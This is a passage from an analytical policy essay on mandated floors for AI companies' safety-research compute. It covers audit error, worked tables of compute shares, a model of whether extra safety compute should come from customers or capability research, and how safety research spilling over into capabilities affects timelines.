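A third-party auditor would check the reports. Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to mislead, but they estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%, though nobody has built such a system. If that figure means 6 percentage points of total compute, the error would be larger than a 5% trial floor, and a company that reported 25% might really be at 19%.

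### The 25% floor in numbers

Larsen and Dean give a made-up disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capability R&D, 4% to other R&D and 4% to safeguard classifiers. If all the other R&D is safety research, the increase needed to meet a 25% floor depends on whether the classifiers also count as safety and whether the floor is a share of all compute or only of R&D compute.

| What counts as safety | Base | Share now | Extra compute needed, as a share of the total |
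|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | All compute | 4% | 21 points |
| Research and classifiers | All compute | 8% | 17 points |
| Research only | R&D compute | 6% | 13 points |

The decision about classifiers changes the requirement by 4 percentage points of the company's total compute, as much as it now uses for all its safety research. An audit error of 6 points would matter more. If the company reported 25% for research but actually used only 19%, it would have added 15 points instead of 21, or about 70% of the required increase.

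The last row of the table uses the same base as Anthropic's figure, R&D compute. The company in the example devotes 4 of its 68 points of R&D compute to safety, which is almost exactly Anthropic's 6%. A proposed floor of 25% applies to all compute, so Anthropic's share has to be converted before the two can be compared. If R&D takes 68% of Anthropic's compute, safety research takes about 4% of the total and would have to grow sixfold to reach the floor. If R&D takes only half, safety research takes 3% and would have to grow more than eightfold. Comparing 6% directly with 25% would understate the required increase as roughly fourfold.

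The required amount would also be a large part of the company's research compute. If R&D kept 68% of all compute, a safety share of 25% of all compute would be 37% of R&D compute. That is slightly more than the third of R&D budgets that Bengio and colleagues asked for, although their proposal concerned money rather than compute.

The two minimums in the AI Futures Project's plan add up to 95%, but in the example the classifiers and idle chips already take 11%. Suppose the law excludes idle chips from the base. The company then has 93 units in use, of which 65.1 must go to customers and 23.3 to safety research, leaving about 4.7. The company can use all 4.7 for capability research if the classifiers count as part of serving customers, but less than 1 if they have to come out of this remainder. How the law counts classifiers could therefore change the company's capability research by a factor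 of seven.

Larsen and Dean also show what the same company might look like after a limit on capability compute.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 21% | 52% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capability R&D's share of compute falls by 45 points. Of those, 31 go to serving customers, 7 to safety research and 7 to classifiers. Safety research and classifiers then total 22%, so the company would still miss a 25% safety floor even if both counted toward it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay a rapid acceleration of AI progress by a year, so a cap can provide a good deal more time even though it adds less safety work than the floor would.

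### Who pays for the extra compute

A floor requires a company to give safety more compute but doesn't specify which other use that compute should come from. Gan studies this choice in a model of a lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The model covers the period from the automation of software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab's total compute doubles every six months.

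Whether extra safety compute should come from customers or capability research depends on how much customers gain when capability research is finished. If the lab can immediately switch all its capability compute to customers, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Delaying the finish then hurts them a lot, so it is better to take the safety compute from customers in the meantime. If the lab can't switch any of it, their share stays at 45%, delay hurts them less, and some of the safety compute should come from capability research. In Gan's main version, the better source changes when customers' share after the finish is 63.5%. A lab that already uses more than 64% of its compute for research should take the extra safety compute from capability research in either case.

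Under the programme that lowers Gan's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, customers give up about two months' worth of services, measured at the average level over the 18-month period. Letting the programme cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

The programme's effect looks more consistent when expressed as accumulated hazard *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The programme roughly halves *H* in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the chance starts at 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it starts at 25%.

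All of this depends on judgements, and the 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of real risk. They are also not a prediction of what a fixed 25% floor would do, because the programme changes the safety share over time.

### When safety research speeds up capabilities

Safety research can also advance capabilities, which could undo part of what a floor achieves. When the AI Futures Project estimated the effects of its plan, it assumed that the 25% of compute used for safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used for capability research. Since the plan leaves only 5% for capability research, this spillover would double the effective compute for advancing capabilities.

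Gan's model gives a way to see what such a spillover would do. In it, the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so halving the compute lowers the pace by only about 30%. If the share for capability research is a constant *x*, the number of months *T* needed to finish is given by

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{1.5}-1\right).$$

The table applies this equation to four ways of dividing the compute. For the last column, every 5 units of safety compute also do the work of 1 unit of capability research, with the starting split adjusted so that it still takes 18 months.

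| Capability / safety / customers | Months to finish, no spillover | Months to finish, with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45, the starting split | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 50 / 25 / 25, customers pay for a 25% floor | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| 30 / 25 / 45, capability research pays for it | 21.0 | 20.2 |
| 5 / 25 / 70, the AI Futures Project's split | 33.1 | 28.3 |

A 25% floor by itself causes little delay. Even if all the extra safety compute comes from capability research, the lab finishes only three months later. If it comes from customers and there are spillovers, the lab finishes slightly sooner than it would without the floor. The safety research might still be well worth having, but it would have less time to work before the most dangerous models arrived. Most of the delay in the AI Futures Project's plan comes from the 70% minimum for customers, and spillovers reduce that delay from about 15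 months to 10.

Spillovers therefore weaken Gan's case for committing to a constant share. The losses under each rule depend on how large the spillovers are, so a share that looked sensible in advance may turn out to be a poor choice. In a 5% trial, auditors could estimate how much the published work had improved the companies' models before the government decided whether to require five times that share.
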